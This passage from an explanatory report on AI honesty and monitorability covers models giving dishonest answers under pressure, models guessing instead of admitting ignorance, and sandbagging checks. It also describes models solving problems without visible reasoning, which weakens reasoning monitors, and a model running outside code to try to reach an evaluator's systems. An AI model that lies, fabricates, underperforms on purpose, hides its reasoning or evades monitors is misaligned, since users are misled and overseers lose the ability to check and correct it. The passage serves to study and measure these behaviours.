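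Training for one score did not consistently raise the others, which suggests that they do not all measure the same thing. A developer who reports more faithful explanations may therefore have improved only one aspect of them. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may differ in larger models. But the result fits the earlier finding that reducing one kind of inconsistency in a model's forecasts did not reduce the others.

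### Reasoning that agrees with a false answer

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains a good example of a reassuring check that provides little evidence of honesty. Meta tested an open 32-billion-parameter programming model on 1,000 cases from MASK, the benchmark of lying under pressure. In about 98% of the tasks, the model's answer matched the conclusion it reached in its reasoning.

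However, in cases where Meta could establish what the model believed, only 44.8% of its answers were honest, even though Meta counted evasive answers as honest. The model's reasoning can match its answers even when they are dishonest, because the reasoning often ends in a decision to say something false. In the MASK case about the recalled medicine, for example, a model could reason that its manager wants it to blame the packaging, decide to do so, and then give that answer.

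Over all 1,000 cases, including those where the model's belief was unclear, about 474 answers were dishonest. If the 98% figure covers the same cases, about 20 answers did not match the reasoning. Even if all 20 were dishonest, the other 454, or 96% of the dishonest answers, would have matched it. A match is therefore at most about 1.04 times as likely with an honest answer as with a dishonest one.

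Reading the reasoning is more useful than checking that it matches the answer. When the judge saw both, the honesty score rose to 55.5%, because the model often stated its real belief or its doubts in the reasoning but left them out of the answer. Meta also found that dishonest answers were more common when the reasoning never acknowledged a conflict between the instructions and the truth. Instructing the model to state what it knew and discuss any such conflict raised the honesty score for answers alone to about 57%. Another open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.3% without this instruction, so such low scores are not inevitable.

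### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model can also mislead a user by answering when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. It has found large differences between leading models.

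A model can have a high guessing rate and still give few wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to 6% of all questions and the second to 5%. Of the answers they give, about 6% of the first model's are wrong, compared with about 9% of the second's. An answer from the first model is therefore more reliable, although that model is far less likely to admit ignorance.

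The firm can calculate these rates only because the questions have known answers. Developers can also use such questions to train a model to say "I don't know" about obscure facts, but the model may still invent a reason for its own behaviour. The rates also don't show whether a model recognised that it was guessing. They are evidence of how readily current models produce an answer without the knowledge to support it, as a model must do to bluff when nobody can check.

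### Hard problems solved without visible reasoning

Much of the evidence about released models comes from reading the reasoning they write before they answer. The o1-preview case was found this way, as was most of what Meta learned about its model's dishonest answers. In the tests on lies that models were trained to tell, the judge that read the reasoning was the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

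A model's readable reasoning could carry a hidden code. To check for this in Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic took the model as it was before its later training and trained one copy on the original written reasoning and another on a paraphrase. Paraphrasing should destroy any code that depends on exact wording. The two copies did about equally well on competition mathematics, so most of the information the model was using was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. The test did not cover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

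Models are getting better at such unwritten reasoning. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports on its tests of models before release. It found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and that models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

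The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra solving mathematics problems without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The earlier models in the tests managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

When a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a problem, a reader can expect to find at least the main steps. Suppose an analyst would need 20 minutes to infer a merger from the executives' travel and meetings. If the mathematics results are a fair guide to other work, an older trading assistant would have had to write down some of that inference, where its owner could have read it. A newer assistant might make the whole inference without writing any of it down, and write only about earnings and share prices.

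Other tests would also weaken if models wrote less visible reasoning. Cooney and colleagues included a lie in their tests only when the model's written reasoning showed a contrary belief, so they would find fewer lies to include. Hint tests would have to rely on explanations that a model gives after answering. OpenAI trains models to write confessions after they answer. Models can do this without visible reasoning, but researchers would then have less to check a confession against.

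### Fabrications that nobody caught

The known cases come from situations where somebody could check what the model said. The auditor had written the search results, Transluce knew o3's tools, and Chen and others had planted the hints. Fabrications about things nobody recorded would not appear among these cases, however common they were.

Larger searches have the same limitation. AISI used an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its evaluations, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. To estimate how many it missed, the institute tried it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. This is a sensible test, but it can't show how often the monitor misses cheating that people also failed to notice. A security alert revealed one attempt, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's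 systems, but a false explanation in a conversation would not set off such an alert.

Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.5 for deliberate underperformance by having a second model grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher then read the transcripts it flagged. Apart from a set of refusals on one test, every flag was the grader's mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that the check would probably miss sufficiently subtle underperformance that the model never put into words.

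Investigators could roughly estimate how many fabrications they had missed by using two separate methods. Suppose one method finds 30 fabrications in a set of transcripts and another finds 20, with 10 in common. The second method has caught a third of the cases the first one found. If it catches a third of all fabrications, there are about 60 in total, and both methods have missed 20. But this assumes that the fabrications one method misses are no more likely to be missed by the other. In practice, both methods will tend to miss well-hidden fabrications, so the true total is probably higher than 60.

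The recorded cases can also make fabrication look more common than it is, because auditors design conversations to provoke bad behaviour and people write about the striking results. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of conversations doesn't give a reliable rate, since provoked cases raise the figure and undetected ones lower it, both by unknown amounts.
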